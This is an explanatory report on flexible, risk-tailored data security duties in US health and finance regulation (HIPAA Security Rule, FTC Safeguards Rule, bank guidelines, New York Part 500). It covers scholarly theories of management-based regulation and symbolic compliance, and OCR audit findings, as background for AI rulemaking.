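# Risk-tailored safety obligations: the record in health and finance, and its use for AI rules

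## How health and finance rules let firms choose their safeguards

Risk-tailored safety obligations, or flexible duties, legally require a firm to protect something, such as patients' records or customers' account details, and to choose safeguards that suit its own size, activities and risks. A fixed requirement, such as a rule that all laptops must be encrypted, instead specifies the safeguard or the deadline for every firm in its scope.

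The United States has relied on flexible data security rules since the early 2000s. Congress set the framework in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, and left the details to agencies. The agencies' rules require each firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, an approach scholars call management-based regulation. Lawmakers now writing similar rules for AI can learn from the two decades of audits, penalties and breach reports that followed.

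Four sets of rules matter here. The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information. It applies to covered entities (health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their claims) and to business associates, the contractors that handle health data for them. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces it. In finance, under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, bank regulators apply a shared set of rules, the Interagency Guidelines, to banks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies its Safeguards Rule to many other firms, including mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and car dealers that lease vehicles. New York State has its own cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, for companies that hold a state banking, insurance or financial services licence.

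### The HIPAA Security Rule: four factors and a test

The Security Rule dates from February 2003, and most organisations had to comply by April 2005. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), starts with duties that bind everyone. A covered entity or business associate must keep its electronic health information confidential, intact and available, guard against threats and improper disclosures that it can reasonably anticipate, and make sure that its staff comply. It may use any measures that allow it to "reasonably and appropriately implement" the rule's standards. In choosing them it must take account of four factors:

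1. its size, complexity and capabilities;
2. its technical infrastructure, including what its hardware and software can do for security;
3. what the security measures cost;
4. how probable the risks to the health information are, and how critical.

The rule assigns no weights to these factors, so a clinic that finds a measure expensive and the risk moderate has to settle the trade-off itself. Unlike the Safeguards Rule and the bank guidelines, the rule formally lists cost as a factor.

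The factors govern how an organisation complies with the standards but do not release it from them. A standard is a broad duty, such as letting only authorised people and programs into systems that hold health data. Most standards have implementation specifications, which are more concrete steps towards meeting them, and each specification is either "required" or "addressable". The matrix at the end of the rule lists 36 specifications. Fourteen are required, including a data backup plan, a unique identifier for each user, and the risk analysis, which is the organisation's own assessment of the threats to the data it holds. The other 22 are addressable, and they include much of what a lay reader would call computer security, such as encryption of stored data and data in transit, automatic logoff, password management, log-in monitoring and protection from malicious software.

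An addressable specification is still a duty. For each one, the organisation has to work through a test:

1. It assesses whether the specification is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its own environment, given how much the safeguard would probably contribute to protecting the data.
2. If the answer is yes, it implements the specification.
3. If the answer is no, it documents why.
4. It then implements an equivalent alternative, if there is one that is reasonable and appropriate.

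The fourth step is also conditional, so an organisation can lawfully adopt neither the safeguard nor a substitute. HHS's *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?* confirms that an organisation may adopt neither encryption nor a substitute if it can meet the standard in some other way and documents its rationale.

The regulation requires a written explanation only where an organisation departs from the specification, but HHS has read the duty more broadly. In a separate answer on addressable specifications, it asks for every choice in writing, with the factors the organisation considered and the results of the risk assessment behind the decision. Small providers are not exempt, and the *HIPAA Security Series* (2007), a set of HHS guidance papers, has them assess encryption in the same way as everyone else. The organisation must keep its records for six years from the day it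 created them or the day they last applied, whichever is later. It must also revisit its measures as circumstances change. The security standards do not require it to file the records with OCR or to get approval before leaving out a safeguard.

These choices depend heavily on the risk analysis. If a clinic never noticed that its laptops hold copies of patient letters, it will assess the need for encryption using the wrong facts, and its written reasons will still look orderly. In January 2025, OCR proposed abolishing the addressable category, according to the *HIPAA Security Proposed Rule Cheat Sheet* (2025), an industry summary, but the category was still in the regulation in June 2026.

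### The financial rules

Banks had to comply first, by July 2001. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, each bank must run a written security program with safeguards "appropriate to the size and complexity of the bank" and to the nature and scope of its activities. The bank identifies foreseeable threats to customer information, estimates their likelihood and potential damage, and checks whether its existing controls are sufficient. It must then consider each of eight measures, including access controls, encryption, employee background checks and intrusion detection systems, and adopt those it concludes are appropriate. The board of directors approves the program and receives a report at least once a year.

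The bank regulators later explained what they expected of smaller institutions in a compliance guide, which the OCC (2005), the supervisor of national banks, sent to chief executives. The guide, which the Federal Reserve also publishes, is stricter about the quality of a bank's risk analysis than about its outcome. A bank may hire a consultant to assess its risks, but a generic account of the weaknesses common to certain systems is inadequate, because the assessment must reflect how the bank has set up its own systems and what business it does. An assessment that covers computers but not paper files is incomplete. The bank must also decide whether its risk assessment warrants encryption. If it does, the bank must use encryption but may choose the method.

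The FTC's Safeguards Rule followed in 2002 with almost the same central formula. The current version, in the eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, requires a written program whose safeguards suit three things:

- the firm's size and complexity;
- the nature and scope of its activities;
- the sensitivity of the customer information it handles.

The firm puts a "Qualified Individual", who may be an outside contractor, in charge of the program. It writes a risk assessment that sets criteria for rating threats and judging existing controls, and states how the firm will mitigate or accept each risk. It then designs safeguards to control those risks, tests them, supervises its service providers and adjusts the program based on the results.

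The Safeguards Rule gives a firm about as much freedom as a bank has, except that it also requires a list of specific measures, much of which the Federal Trade Commission added when it amended the rule in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). The firm must now encrypt all customer information, whether stored or in transit over external networks, unless it determines that encryption is infeasible. It must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires anyone who logs in to any of its information systems to give two different kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a physical token. The Qualified Individual can give written approval for a substitute that is about as secure or better.

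### An open standard, a default or a threshold

These rules fit duties to firms by three different methods, and the same rule often uses more than one.

An open standard sets an aim and a test for meeting it, and leaves everything else to the firm. The usual example is "appropriate to the size and complexity of the bank", and the bank guidelines rely almost entirely on that test. They list eight measures for a bank to consider, and a bank that considers all eight and adopts six may fully comply. An examiner who disagrees has to argue that the bank's judgement was wrong for that bank's circumstances.

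A default names a safeguard and lets the firm depart from it for documented reasons. A firm that omits the safeguard has to explain why, so an examiner can check for either the safeguard or a written reason. The wording of the exception determines how much choice the firm keeps, as the treatment of stored data shows.

| Rule | Starting point for stored data | Ground for departing | What the firm must then do |
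|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency Guidelines | Consider encryption | The bank concludes that it is not appropriate | Nothing specific; the written risk assessment has to support the choice |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Encrypt if reasonable and appropriate | Encryption is not reasonable and appropriate for this organisation; cost counts | Document why; adopt an equivalent measure if that is reasonable and appropriate |
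| Safeguards Rule | Encrypt | Encryption is infeasible | Use effective alternative controls that the Qualified Individual has reviewed and approved |
| Part 500 | Encrypt, under a written policy; small firms are exempt | Encryption is infeasible | Use effective alternative controls that the security chief approves in writing and reviews every year |

Showing that a safeguard is "infeasible" is much harder than showing that it is "not reasonable and appropriate". A lender that could encrypt its files but would rather spend the money elsewhere has no good argument under the Safeguards Rule, whereas a clinic may consider cost. The two stricter rules also require a substitute in every case. In all four regimes, though, the person who approves the exception works for the firm or is under contract to it.

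The third method is the threshold. The lawmaker sorts firms in advance into tiers, using a number that is easy to check, and each tier has its own list of obligations. A firm's own view of its risks does not affect its tier.

The Safeguards Rule has one such threshold, which exempts firms that maintain customer information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from four provisions: the detailed requirements for a written risk assessment, the schedule of annual penetration tests (simulated attacks) and six-monthly vulnerability checks, the written incident response plan, and the yearly report to the board. The rest of the rule still applies, so these firms must appoint a Qualified Individual, base their security program on a risk assessment, encrypt customer information, use multi-factor authentication and regularly test their key controls. The FTC thus spares small firms mainly planning, paperwork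 and scheduled testing, and keeps the technical defaults.

New York sorts firms more elaborately. The thresholds now in force come from the New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), which took effect on 1 November 2023 and phased in its new duties over the following two years. A firm qualifies for the limited exemption if it meets any one of three tests:

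- fewer than 20 employees and independent contractors, counting those of its affiliates;
- less than $7.5 million in gross annual revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, counting all of its own business and its affiliates' business in New York;
- less than $15 million in year-end total assets, counting its affiliates' assets.

An exempt firm does not have to appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), run penetration tests, adopt an encryption policy or write an incident response plan. It must still carry out a risk assessment and review it at least once a year, keep written security policies, limit who can see which information, and train staff annually. It must also report serious incidents within 72 hours and file a yearly statement on whether it complied.

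New York's strictest tier covers "Class A" companies. To qualify, a company's own operations and its affiliates' New York operations must together have grossed at least $20 million a year for two fiscal years running. The company must also have, counting affiliates worldwide, either more than 2,000 employees on average over those two years or more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Only affiliates that share information systems, security resources or part of a security program with the company count. Besides the ordinary duties, Class A companies must commission independent audits of their security program, monitor accounts that have special powers over their systems, block commonly used passwords, and install tools that detect suspicious activity on individual machines and collect security logs in one place. The requirement to install those tools is a default within the tier, since the CISO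 may approve an equivalent in writing.

Thresholds are easy to apply, but headcount and revenue are sometimes poor stand-ins for risk. Since any one test is enough in New York, a firm with 15 staff and several billion dollars in assets can claim the small-firm exemption, however sensitive its files. The FTC's count of consumers is closer to the potential harm, though it ignores how revealing each record is. Firms can also structure themselves to stay under a threshold. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, reported the department's position that the exemption is for small businesses and was never for small branches of large companies. It also noted that a group with under $7.5 million of New York business could in theory still qualify by licensing a single subsidiary and running all of that business through it.

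### A clinic and a hospital decide about laptops

In a hypothetical example of the HIPAA test, a clinic has two doctors and four laptops, one of which a doctor takes home, and a hospital has 4,000 laptops. Both must decide whether to encrypt their laptops.

The clinic begins with its risk analysis. Its patient records are with an online provider, but its laptops also hold downloaded letters and scans, so a thief who took one would get health information. The clinic then considers the four factors. It has no technical staff, only a contractor who visits when something breaks. The laptops came with disk encryption built in, which the contractor could turn on in an hour or two, though the recovery keys would need to be stored carefully. Theft from cars is common, and the letters contain diagnoses. On those facts, encryption is almost certainly reasonable and appropriate, and the clinic should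 turn it on. The clinic's small size is a weak reason not to, because encryption would cost so little.

Clinics deciding whether to encrypt should also consider that organisations have to notify patients after a breach of "unsecured" health information. The American Medical Association warned doctors, in a fact sheet for small practices, that an intruder's access to unencrypted data on a laptop or tablet is such a breach.

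Now suppose that one of the four machines is an old laptop that runs an ultrasound scanner, and that the scanner's software stops working when the disk is encrypted. Here the clinic can reasonably answer no. It writes down that encryption would disable the scanner, and it looks for an equivalent. It might keep the laptop in a locked room and move the images each evening to an encrypted drive, deleting the local copies. Its file would then contain:

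- the risk analysis, which names the scanner laptop and the data on it;
- the decision to encrypt the other three machines, with the factors behind it;
- the reason for not encrypting the fourth, and the substitute measure;
- a date, and a note to look again when the clinic replaces the scanner.

Two pages would probably be enough, since the rule sets no minimum length.

The hospital applies the same test with different inputs. Its engineers can encrypt machines centrally and confirm from a console that encryption is on. The total bill is larger, but the cost per laptop is probably lower, and the hospital is far more likely to lose a laptop. If one laptop in a hundred goes missing each year, the clinic should expect to lose one about every 25 years and the hospital about 40 a year. The clinic might sincerely argue that theft is unlikely, but the hospital could not. However, a patient whose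 letter is on one particular laptop faces the same risk in both places, and none of the four factors requires an organisation to consider the risk from that patient's point of view.

The hospital will face the scanner problem many times over. It would be sensible to decide by class of device, with a written policy of encrypting everything by default and a register that gives the reason, substitute measure and responsible person for each class of exception. Its risk analysis has to cover every system that holds health information, so a hospital that buys new equipment every month will have to update it often. Like the clinic, it keeps these records for six years and sends them to OCR only if OCR asks.

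If the clinic's two doctors were tax preparers with 1,500 clients, the Safeguards Rule would apply to them, but they would fall below its 5,000-consumer threshold and need no written risk assessment. They would still have to encrypt their clients' files unless encryption was infeasible, so they would have less paperwork and less discretion than the doctors. If they ran a two-person insurance agency in New York, Part 500's encryption section would not apply to them. They would still need multi-factor authentication for remote access, unless a larger company's security program already covered them. Larger firms can depart from that requirement when their CISO approves an equally secure control in writing. A two-person agency doesn't have to have a CISO, and without one, nobody there can approve an exception.

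## Why regulators leave the choice to firms, and why that can fail

Congress or the agencies could have required every clinic to encrypt every laptop. That rule would have been easier for clinics to follow than a four-factor test, and far easier for OCR to check. The argument for letting clinics choose is mostly that a regulator may know too little to choose for them, and the argument against it is mostly that clinics may not have enough reason to choose well.

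### When a duty to plan beats a fixed rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. The regulator can require the firm to study its own hazards and decide what to do about them while it is planning, prescribe a technology or procedure while it is acting, or set a result that it must reach at the end.

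Rules that tell firms what steps to take work well when firms operate in much the same way with stable technology, because one good solution will fit nearly all of them. Rules that tell firms what results to achieve work well when the regulator can measure those results cheaply. Both kinds of rule work badly when firms differ and results are hard to measure, and Coglianese and Lazer argue that this is when the case for requiring firms to plan is strongest. They find many faults in planning requirements too, but weigh them against the faults of the alternatives.

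Meat processing is one example. Federal inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Plants also make products as different as raw ground beef and meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required each plant to find the points in its own process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor those points and keep records.

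Data security seems to fit the same description. A two-doctor clinic and a hospital with 4,000 laptops have few systems in common, and both replace their technology often. Results are also hard to measure, because a year without a successful attack does not prove that a firm's defences work. Thaw (2014) points out in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* that attackers may never have tried the weak spot. He observes that professionals and regulators therefore judge security by whether a firm follows certain practices.

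Coglianese and Lazer expect two further benefits. Managers are more likely to find their own rules reasonable and therefore follow them. Compulsory analysis can also uncover improvements that would pay for themselves but that the firm never looked for, because the search cost more than it expected to gain. A Massachusetts law offers a direct test of this idea because it requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. These were self-reports, though, and some of the projects might have gone ahead without the law.

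### What firms know

Thaw goes further on security, arguing that private firms have better information than regulators about both threats and defences, and that information security was not the main expertise of the agencies involved when Congress passed HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Congress told the health department to consult private organisations and rely on the recommendations of an advisory committee with industry members when it wrote the security standards. Thaw calls this a deliberate form of regulatory capture. Scholars normally use that term to criticise an industry's control of its regulator, but Thaw defends the arrangement as the way to use what firms know.

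Thaw also gives an example of a fixed incentive steering security spending toward one measure. State breach notification laws require firms to tell people when their data has been exposed, but exempt data that the firm had encrypted. The security chief of a large healthcare organisation told him that security investment had essentially moved to encryption as a result. Even so, Thaw does not recommend flexible duties alone, because his comparison of breach rates favoured a blend of flexible and fixed rules.

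His argument is weakest for small firms. He interviewed security chiefs at leading multinational corporations, who may well know more than a federal agency does. A clinic whose only technical help is a visiting contractor almost certainly doesn't, because an agency can hire specialists and study attacks on thousands of organisations, while the clinic sees only the attacks on itself.

### Whose losses the clinic counts

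Even a well-informed clinic may make a choice that is bad for its patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 2%. A breach would cost the clinic $400,000 and its patients a total of $3 million.

| Yearly figures | Clinic | Patients | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard (5%) | $20,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 |
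| Expected loss with it (2%) | $8,000 | $60,000 | $68,000 |
| Gain from the safeguard | $12,000 | $90,000 | $102,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Net result | −$48,000 | +$90,000 | +$42,000 |

The safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole, but the clinic has good reason to decline it, even though it has judged the risk correctly. The clinic would buy any safeguard with the same effect that cost less than $12,000, such as the nearly free disk encryption on its laptops. One that cost more than $102,000 would not be worth buying even for society. The clinic's choice therefore conflicts with society's interest only when the price is between $12,000 and $102,000.

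A fine can close the gap if the clinic expects to lose more than $48,000 a year by leaving the safeguard out. If the regulator punishes the omission 1% of the time, the fine has to be about $4.8 million, twelve times what a breach would cost the clinic. Few two-doctor clinics could pay that, and raising a fine beyond what a firm owns does not deter it any further. At a 10% chance of punishment, $480,000 would be enough. The regulator could instead wait for breaches and fine every breached clinic that lacked the safeguard. Clinics without it have a breach in one year out of twenty, so a fine of $960,000 would be enough if the regulator always imposed it.

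The clinic would also change its decision if it gave more weight to its patients' losses, either because the law made it pay for them or because its doctors cared. It breaks even when it treats a breach as a $2 million loss, so it would have to count $1.6 million of the patients' $3 million, a little over half. Many doctors may give their patients' losses that much weight. The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows the probabilities, but a doctor who has just read about a breach at a neighbouring practice may overestimate them.

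Coglianese and Lazer model the same problem in two stages, with one expected penalty for failing to plan and another for writing a plan and ignoring it. If planning costs the clinic an invented $5,000, the clinic will write an honest plan only if it expects to lose more than $53,000 by having none, and will carry it out only if it expects to lose more than $48,000 by ignoring it. A regulator that penalizes firms for ignoring their plans but not for failing to write one therefore gives them a reason not to plan. In Coglianese and Lazer's own example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving, so it will spend up to $100,000 on planning. It then learns of another 10% chance that planning will uncover something the regulator would force it to do at a cost of $2 million. Planning now has an expected loss of $100,000 even before the firm pays for it, so the firm won't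 plan.

Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a firm with too little reason to plan or to follow through, so the regulator has to check both. That is hard, because the clinic can spend its $5,000 on a plan that overlooks the problem, which costs less than defying the rule, and only an inspector who understood its systems would notice. They concede that a firm may find it easiest to hide the same hazards its expertise would help it find.

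In 2000–01 the USDA reviewed 47 meat plants in depth, slightly under 1% of those it inspects, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. The USDA had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan.

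Yet Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rule took effect. Planning may have helped even where the documents were poor. But the figures come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the USDA had also set limits for Salmonella and tested for it, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the planning duty.

### Compliance as a symbol

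The clinic in the arithmetic knows that it is saving money. The sociologist Edelman (2016) described a way for rules to fail without anyone meaning to evade them. Her subject, in the book *Working Law*, was US employment discrimination law, and her question was why so much inequality had survived fifty years of it. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, sets out her answer as a sequence:

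1. Legislators pass a law with vague terms, such as a ban on discrimination that does not define the word.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers work out what the law means for their employer, and treat it mainly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They create visible structures, such as policies, training, complaint procedures and diversity offices, and companies copy them from one another.
4. Those structures become the place where staff apply the law from day to day, by the company's own standards.
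5. The company uses the structures to discourage or defeat complaints.
6. Judges start by mentioning the structures, later treat them as relevant evidence, and in the end sometimes accept their existence as proof of compliance.

Some of these structures do real good. But a company can have a policy it never enforces or a diversity officer with no power, and a court may not see the difference. This is symbolic compliance, and it calls for a different remedy from the incentive problem. Higher fines should push the clinic in the arithmetic example to buy the safeguard. But if the regulator judges firms by their paperwork, higher fines will mostly lead them to produce more paperwork.

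Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, uses broad terms such as privacy "by design" and rewards record-keeping. He found privacy professionals assessing the risk to the company instead of the risk to consumers. One article in an industry journal acknowledged that the GDPR ties safeguards to the danger for users, then devoted most of its space to how written impact assessments could reduce a company's exposure to penalties. The same could happen to a risk analysis under the HIPAA Security Rule. The rule concerns risks to health information, but a clinic could easily fill in the form with risks to itself.

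Other scholars think the law has more substance. Margot Kaminski argues that official guidance makes the GDPR's vague terms specific, and Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that lawyers can learn what the FTC expects from its accumulated settlements. Waldman answers that the FTC averages about ten privacy cases a year, so companies decide what the terms mean in practice long before any authority rules on them. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers who treated the law as a minimum, and several described themselves as stewards of customers' data. But Bamberger and Mulligan had chosen officers known as leaders in the field, and Waldman's interviews with engineers suggest that such views often failed to reach the people who design the products.

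Waldman gathered his material from interviews, industry conferences, webinars and trade literature. This evidence can show how symbolic compliance comes about, but not how common it is, and he says that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers. A company often profits from using its customers' data, so it has a motive to keep privacy rules weak, but it gains nothing when a thief steals the data. Symbolic compliance should therefore be a smaller problem in data security than in privacy, though probably not a negligible one.

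Regulators can fight it by making the planning duty more specific, but Coglianese and Lazer describe a trade-off. A duty to do what is "appropriate" is too vague for inspectors to enforce fairly, and a friendly inspector can use the vagueness to favour a firm. But every added detail removes some of the flexibility that justified the approach. Regulators often compromise by keeping the binding rule general and putting the detail in guidance, which firms may then treat as binding anyway. Coglianese and Nash, who support the approach, conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that it can bring positive results, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

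### What each theory predicts

The three accounts lead to different expectations about the record in health and finance.

| Evidence | Firms know best | Firms count only their own losses | Compliance is symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Risk analyses describe the firm's real systems, and safeguards differ as risks differ | Firms do what is cheap and skip what is costly; where they expect no inspection, even the risk analysis is missing | Nearly every firm has the documents, but they are generic and daily practice does not match them |
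| Penalties | Modest penalties for missing or ignored plans are enough | Firms respond to the size of the penalty multiplied by its likelihood, and ignore rare fines | Penalties fall on firms with poor files, and regulators accept good files as a defence |
| Breach counts | Breaches fall at firms under the rules, compared with similar firms outside them | Breaches fall mainly where they hurt the firm itself, or where the law makes it pay | Breaches barely change while documented compliance improves |
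| Firm size | Large firms with security staff choose well; small firms without them choose poorly | Large firms buy more protection, because they have more to lose from a breach | Large firms have better files, and not necessarily better protection |

Audits can distinguish between the last two columns. A missing risk analysis fits poorly with Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, which predicts a tidy document in every office. It suggests that the firm doesn't expect the regulator to visit. A polished analysis in an office full of unprotected laptops would support Edelman's theory.

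Breach counts are harder to interpret, for the reason Thaw gives. They may fall because defences improved or because there were fewer attacks, and they may rise only because firms started reporting. Without a comparison group that faced similar attacks and reporting duties, a national total is not evidence for any of the three over the others.

Firm size is a poor way to tell whether firms choose weak safeguards because they lack knowledge or because they lack incentives, since both explanations predict that large firms will do better. In the invented example, a hospital that would lose $4 million in a breach gains $120,000 a year from the safeguard. It would buy the safeguard at $60,000 without being required to, even if its staff knew no more than the clinic's contractor. Symbolic compliance is easier to isolate, by comparing hospitals of similar size that have the same written policies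 but differ in how much their staff use them.

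## What audits found

Investigators usually read a firm's risk analysis only after a breach, and breached firms may be worse than the rest. Audits of firms chosen at random avoid that problem. OCR ran a pilot round in 2011 and 2012, with on-site visits to 115 covered entities, and a larger round in 2016 and 2017 that produced the best public figures on how ordinary firms handle a flexible duty.

### How OCR chose and rated the firms

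In the second round, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates. According to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), OCR sorted covered entities by type, size, location, affiliations and public or private ownership, then used an algorithm to draw names at random from each category. It also checked whether the chosen entities were already under investigation or had a conflict of interest with the contractor helping to run the audits. The audited entities then listed their own contractors, and OCR picked the business associates at random from the combined list. Of the 166 covered entities, 150 were health care providers, including 83 practitioners, 27 pharmacies and 25 hospitals.

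The auditors never visited. Each firm received an email asking for documents and had ten business days to upload them. Auditors compared the documents with a published protocol, sent the firm draft findings and took its reply into account in the final report. They rated each duty from 1 to 5:

1. The firm complies.
2. The firm substantially meets the criteria, with some weaknesses.
3. The firm has tried, but its implementation is inadequate or it has misunderstood the duty.
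4. The firm has made a negligible effort, for example by copying its policies straight from an association's template.
5. The firm sent no evidence of a serious attempt.

OCR treated 1 and 2 as good results and said that firms with anything lower needed to take remedial action.

A desk audit measures paperwork, so a clinic would score well for an excellent file even if its laptops were unprotected, and badly if it encrypted every laptop but never wrote down why. The ratings can therefore show whether firms did the analysis that a flexible duty depends on, but they are weak evidence of how safe the data was.

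### Most firms failed on risk analysis

OCR assigned 63 of the covered entities to a security audit, which tested two duties, risk analysis and risk management. Risk management means adopting measures that reduce the risks a firm has found to a reasonable level. Nine of the 63 scored 2 on risk analysis, and none scored 1. Four scored 1 or 2 on risk management. Among the 41 business associates, seven passed on risk analysis and five on risk management.

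The percentages are rough because they come from only 63 firms. If those firms were a simple random sample of all covered entities, the true share with an adequate risk analysis could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. Even 25% would be a poor result for a duty that had applied to most covered entities since 2005.

The audits found several of the kinds of failure that the theories in the previous section predicted. Thirteen of the 63 covered entities got a 5 on risk analysis, and another 21 got a 4. Some firms sent irrelevant papers, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage or a conflict-of-interest form for staff to sign. These firms probably did not expect anyone to check. Some firms sent template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted them or put them into practice. This is closer to the symbolic compliance that Edelman described, although a two-doctor clinic might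 also buy a template because it did not know what else to do.

Lack of knowledge probably explains much of the rest. Many firms had hired outside companies to do the risk analysis, and those companies frequently failed to meet the requirements. Some firms thought that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. These firms were willing to spend some money on compliance, so weak incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

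Firms with partial evidence of risk management commonly sent documents they had prepared for a separate federal program, which pays hospitals and clinicians for using electronic health records. That program also requires a security risk analysis, but only of data in the certified records system. The analysis would not cover the letters on the hypothetical clinic's laptops. These firms seem to have analysed only the systems on which their payments depended.

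In a few cases, firms improved their risk management or failed to keep it up. One small provider's risk analysis was inadequate in 2010, much better in 2013 and detailed in 2015. Another firm adopted an appropriate risk management plan in 2013 but never updated it. Some firms planned to encrypt their data but had not done so, or took unreasonably long.

### Fixed requirements did not always do better

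OCR audited the other 103 covered entities on privacy and breach notification duties, most of which are fixed requirements. It assigned firms to the two audits at random, so the two groups should be similar. For each duty, the percentages below leave out firms to which it did not apply, such as those without a website.

| Duty | Type | Firms scoring 1 or 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send breach letters on time, within 60 days at most | Fixed | 73 of 96 | 76% |
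| Post the privacy notice prominently online | Fixed | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| Put the required contents in the privacy notice | Fixed | 36 of 103 | 35% |
| Put the required contents in breach letters | Fixed | 29 of 98 | 30% |
| Give patients access to their records | Mostly fixed | 11 of 103 | 11% |
| Analyse risks | Flexible | 9 of 63 | 14% |
| Manage risks | Flexible | 4 of 63 | 6% |

Specific wording was not enough to produce compliance, since scores on the five fixed duties ranged from 76% down to 11%. Firms did slightly worse on patient access than on risk analysis, and only 2% got full marks for the contents of their privacy notice.

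Neither visibility nor cost explains the pattern. About two-thirds of the privacy notices were inadequate, even though anyone can read a notice on a clinic's website. A breach letter that tells patients how to protect themselves costs about as much to send as one that doesn't.

A better explanation is the number of separate things a firm has to get right. Posting a notice or meeting a deadline is a single task. A breach letter needs five kinds of content, including a description of the data involved and the steps patients should take. Patient access, as OCR audited it, involves eight provisions of the regulation, which staff have to follow each time someone asks for a record. Firms got posting and deadlines right about three times out of four. If they got each item right at that rate, and the items were independent, 24% would get all five parts of the breach letter right and 10% would get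 all eight access provisions right. The actual shares were 30% for breach letters and 11% for patient access.

The match is closer than the assumption justifies. The items are not independent, because a careful firm tends to be careful about everything, and a firm can score 2 despite some weaknesses. The privacy notice does not fit either. Its list of required contents is longer than the breach letter's, yet firms did slightly better on it, probably because HHS publishes model notices that they can fill in with their own details. But the general pattern is plausible, and the errors OCR found on patient access support it. Many firms said they had 60 days to answer a request when the limit was 30. Some made patients sign an authorisation form that the rule does not require, and one did not record the dates of the request or its response. Many also said they had never received a request, which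 OCR doubted because patients commonly ask for lab results or a copy of a bill.

On this account, risk analysis is one of the more difficult duties. The firm has to find all the health information it holds, identify threats, rate their likelihood and impact, and repeat the exercise when its systems change. Copying a model probably helped firms with privacy notices, which have a list of required contents, but a copied risk analysis is one of the grounds for a rating of 4, because the firm has to describe its own systems.

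Vague wording seems to have added some confusion. Firms could reply to their draft findings, and some said they had misinterpreted the law or OCR's request for documents. They included 20 of the 56 firms that replied on risk analysis, 20 of 53 on risk management, 12 of 67 on the contents of the privacy notice, and 1 of 74 on patient access. The wish to excuse a bad report is unlikely to explain these differences, because firms that failed on patient access had the same motive to plead misunderstanding and hardly ever did.

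These scores do not represent compliance with HIPAA in general. OCR chose the provisions, including risk analysis and patient access, partly because its 2012 audits and recent enforcement work had found weak compliance with them.

### What OCR did not test or follow up

The fairest test of flexible duties would compare safeguards of the same kind, such as unique user identifiers, which are required, and automatic logoff, which is addressable. OCR's 2016–2017 audits checked neither. In *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2024), the department's internal watchdog, reported that those audits tested only 8 of the 180 requirements in OCR's own protocol. Only two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both were administrative, so the auditors examined no physical safeguards, such as locked rooms, and no technical ones,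 such as encryption. OCR also planned a smaller set of comprehensive on-site audits but never carried them out.

Firms that did badly in the audits faced few consequences. OCR identified more than 70 firms with serious compliance problems and opened follow-up reviews of three, one of them about security. It did not require audited firms to fix the problems that auditors found, and it did not check whether they had. The inspector general concluded that OCR's oversight of the program was not effective at improving the firms' cybersecurity. That conclusion rests on how OCR ran the audits, since nobody had measured the firms' security before and after.

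OCR replied that it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance, and that firms might stop taking part if it forced them to fix problems. It also argued that the law lets a firm pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan. The inspector general answered that a firm that pays must still comply. OCR's claim that it lacks money is easier to accept, since the complaints it received each year rose from 11,426 to 46,401 between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, while its investigative staff fell from 130 to 91.

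The HHS Office of Inspector General made four recommendations. OCR accepted three, including one to cover physical and technical safeguards in future audits, and the inspector general has since recorded those three as implemented. OCR rejected the fourth, to make sure that firms correct the deficiencies auditors find, and the inspector general closed it as unimplemented in July 2026.

If audits are voluntary, as claimed, the 2016–2017 figures may overstate compliance, because any firms that declined to take part probably had worse files than those that agreed.

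### A third round, without results so far

OCR has given conflicting accounts of whether it began another round of audits in 2024. Its web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, states that the 2024–2025 audits have begun and will cover 50 firms. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR's Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway* reports that Timothy Noonan, OCR's deputy director for health information privacy, said they began in December 2024. But OCR told lawmakers that it initiated no audits in 2024 because it lacked money, in that year's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule Compliance*.

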